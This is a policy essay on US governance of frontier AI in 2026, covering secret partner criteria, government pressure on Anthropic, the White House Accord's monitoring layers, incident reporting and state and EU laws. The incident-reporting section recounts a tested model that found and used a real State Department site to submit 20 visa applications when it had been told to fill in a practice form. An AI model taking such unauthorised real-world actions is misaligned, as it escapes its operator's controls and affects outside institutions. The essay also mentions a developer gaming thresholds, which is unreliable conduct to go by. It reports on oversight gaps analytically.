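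Officials have said little in public to defend the secrecy, but there is a reasonable security case for it. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that a published benchmark could help adversaries. A developer could also train a model to score just below a published threshold, and details of where the government stores models would help anyone planning to steal one.

These are good reasons to withhold test questions, scores and storage arrangements. But they don't justify withholding the conditions for becoming a partner, the application process, or the consequences of refusing to take part. The US government publishes its conditions for laboratories that want to handle anthrax, where the danger from a bad applicant is at least as obvious. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar comparison with banks, whose customers and outside auditors know what counts as a violation even though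 they can't see everything an examiner sees.

The White House generally left smaller developers and open-source companies out of its conversations about the framework, Gold reported. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A large company that has read the framework can also prepare its next model for review, which a start-up can't.

It's less clear that the framework as a whole favours large companies. Nolan notes that some people think companies left out could catch up faster because they face fewer obstacles. A start-up also gains something by launching a month before a reviewed competitor. A "government-approved" label can't attract many customers while the government doesn't say which models it reviewed. But a developer could advertise the review itself, and a bank choosing between two suppliers might well be impressed. The secrecy probably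 does favour the participating companies, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

### When a request is hard to refuse

A request is meaningfully voluntary if a company that refuses is no worse off than if nobody had asked. It is doubtful whether several of the government's requests in 2026 met that standard.

In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to grant the military unrestricted use of its model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to meet national-defence needs. Hegseth chose the label. It is far from clear that the Act could make a company retrain a model, but Hegseth was threatening to do more than refuse to buy from Anthropic.

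The government also pressured Anthropic's customers. In mid-July the Air Force told many large military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software behind their weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A threat like this can make contractors hesitate over their next purchase even after officials withdraw it.

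Before the export order in June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or face licensing restrictions, according to an unnamed source in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). The same source said Anthropic had already completed pre-release testing with the government. If so, voluntary testing did not protect the company, which could make it harder for officials to persuade other developers to volunteer.

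Under the August framework, a developer can legally release a model over officials' objections, whereas a licensing office can refuse permission and has to follow a procedure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, therefore overstates when he calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after accepting a limited preview, and Anthropic's expansion of Glasswing was larger than the one officials had opposed in April.

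A developer with more to lose is less free to refuse a government request. A company with foreign customers, foreign engineers and defence contracts has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. A small American start-up with none of these could ignore a request, though officials might never make one. The arrangement therefore puts the most pressure on the companies that already cooperate most and the least on newcomers, who may be less careful.

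### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. It runs to a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised four layers of control:

1. They monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models don't break into other systems.
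2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Accord's controls also don't appear to cover the rest of the industry. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, Business Standard reports, so two companies could hire auditors who check quite different things. The Accord does acknowledge that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

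The companies and the administration set dates on 3 December, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

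The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are due. That can work if they help write the standards, but they would then be auditing controls they had helped design.

None of these commitments concerns who receives a model. An auditor might still improve controlled release indirectly. For example, one who tested Anthropic's monitoring on every route into its models could have noticed that the biological-weapons filters had been off on its vendors' platforms for months. But the auditor would have no reason to ask why a water company failed to get Mythos 5, or whether a bank got the model because it was a large customer.

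### The October demand for incident reports

The administration's demands became firmer in October, at least in tone. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The State Department processed none of the applications.

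The next day Trump's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the harm. It called this a national-security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The Force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

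No general federal duty seems to lie behind this statement. Delo states that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that the Accord sets no reporting duty or deadline either. The Force is not a regulator. Its own later conduct also suggests that the obligation did not yet exist:

- On 15 October the Force held its first formal meeting and discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
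- On 16 October the NSA, CISA and NIST published practices for handling incidents, which were voluntary.
- On 17 October Clayton was still describing why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

In November the Force changed its approach and urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage more reporting, according to Bloomberg's account in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Hoefer notes that a frank report shows what engineers knew and when, which helps other developers prevent a repeat but also helps anyone who wants to sue. An official who could already compel reports would have less need to offer companies this protection.

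Existing laws can still apply to particular conduct. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. On 4 November Emil Michael, one of the Force's vice chairs, promised that within a week or two he would publish all the laws that apply to AI developers. He warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write something that "could kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

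Even a binding version would only partly cover controlled release. The October practices define a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that get past its operator's controls. The visa applications fit that definition, but the forum group's use of Mythos Preview in April does not, because people were directing the model. Michael's separate reporting process is meant to include breaches and jailbreaks, so it might cover the forum group's use. An approved partner that quietly used its access to attack a competitor could go unreported under both, unless the developer discovered the attack and chose to report it.

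### State and European laws

Some binding duties exist outside federal law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which is largely modelled on it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their main duties on the largest developers of frontier models. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties, the strictest of which apply to models that pose systemic risks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
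|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers must follow their own published framework for assessing catastrophic risks | Much the same as California | Providers of the riskiest models must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards |
| Disclosure | The framework, a public report on each new model, and incident reports to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The framework, reports on new models, and incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documents for the authorities on request, and reports of serious incidents |
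| Outside audit | Not required, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Not required | No general duty to hire an auditor; the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Choice of recipients | No rule | No rule | No rule |

SB 53 comes closest to addressing controlled release, through its definition of deployment. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to outsiders, unless they are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. Releasing a model to 50 selected partners so they can repair their own software would therefore normally count as deployment, and the developer would have to publish a report that includes any general restrictions on use. A resident of Los Angeles could learn from the report that only vetted defenders may use the model, but not whether the city's water company is among them.

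California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which covers part of the gap before release. A developer must follow its published framework, so a promise in it has some legal force. But the developer can still rewrite the framework, and even drop a pledge to pause, if it publishes the change and its reasons.

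The Hugging Face breach showed weaknesses in the reporting rules. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. Most incident categories in SB 53, the California law, require death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from developers, victims, researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

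The administration may also challenge some state requirements. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflict with his policy, including any that violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information (Federal Register, 2025). If a court struck down California's reporting requirement on those grounds, a federal requirement to name recipients would probably face the same objection.

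### Repairing the order

The Federation of American Scientists has the best-developed proposal for repairing Executive Order 14409. It calls for outside assessment of models and published criteria for trusted partners. The assessment would follow the procedure of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The Federation accepts that this would take extra time, but considers the delay manageable because the research centres it has in mind already have secure facilities, technical staff and Pentagon contracts.

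Of the two changes, publishing the criteria would help applicants more. A rural electricity company could see what it lacked and fix it, and a journalist could ask why officials had accepted a bank that didn't qualify. Some applicants would tailor their paperwork to the criteria, so someone would still have to check the evidence. Neither change alone would bring in a developer that chooses not to take part.

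The table lists what could close each gap. The entries are judgements, and those in the last column are based on the assumption that a president can instruct federal agencies by executive order but needs a statute to impose general duties on developers.

| Gap | Possible repair | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret criteria for partners | NIST publishes them | The president |
| No appeal | Written reasons, and a review by someone who did not make the first decision | The president, for objections by officials; Congress, for refusals by developers |
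| No record of recipients | Yearly totals by industry and country, with the full list for a congressional committee | The president, for partners chosen with officials; Congress, for the rest |
| Developers that stay out or change their promises | Mandatory testing above a capability threshold | Congress |
| Internal use | A report to the government before staff start using a model above the threshold widely | Congress |
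| Open-weight models | Testing before publication of the weights | Congress, effectively for American developers only |

Trump could therefore quickly correct much of the secrecy and unfairness on the government's side while keeping participation voluntary. Government contracts could fill some of the other gaps by requiring suppliers to report internal use or keep a record of recipients. But these terms would bind only companies that want the government's business, and Anthropic's experience shows how easily officials can mix them with other demands.

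Another idea is to let the industry regulate itself under supervision. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up an organisation for safety and security standards. One model is FINRA, which writes rules for American brokers and can fine or expel them. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency oversees it. An AI version without such a law could set common vetting standards, so that a security firm would not have to prove the same facts to three developers. But it could not stop members from leaving, and they would be competitors agreeing on which customers to refuse.
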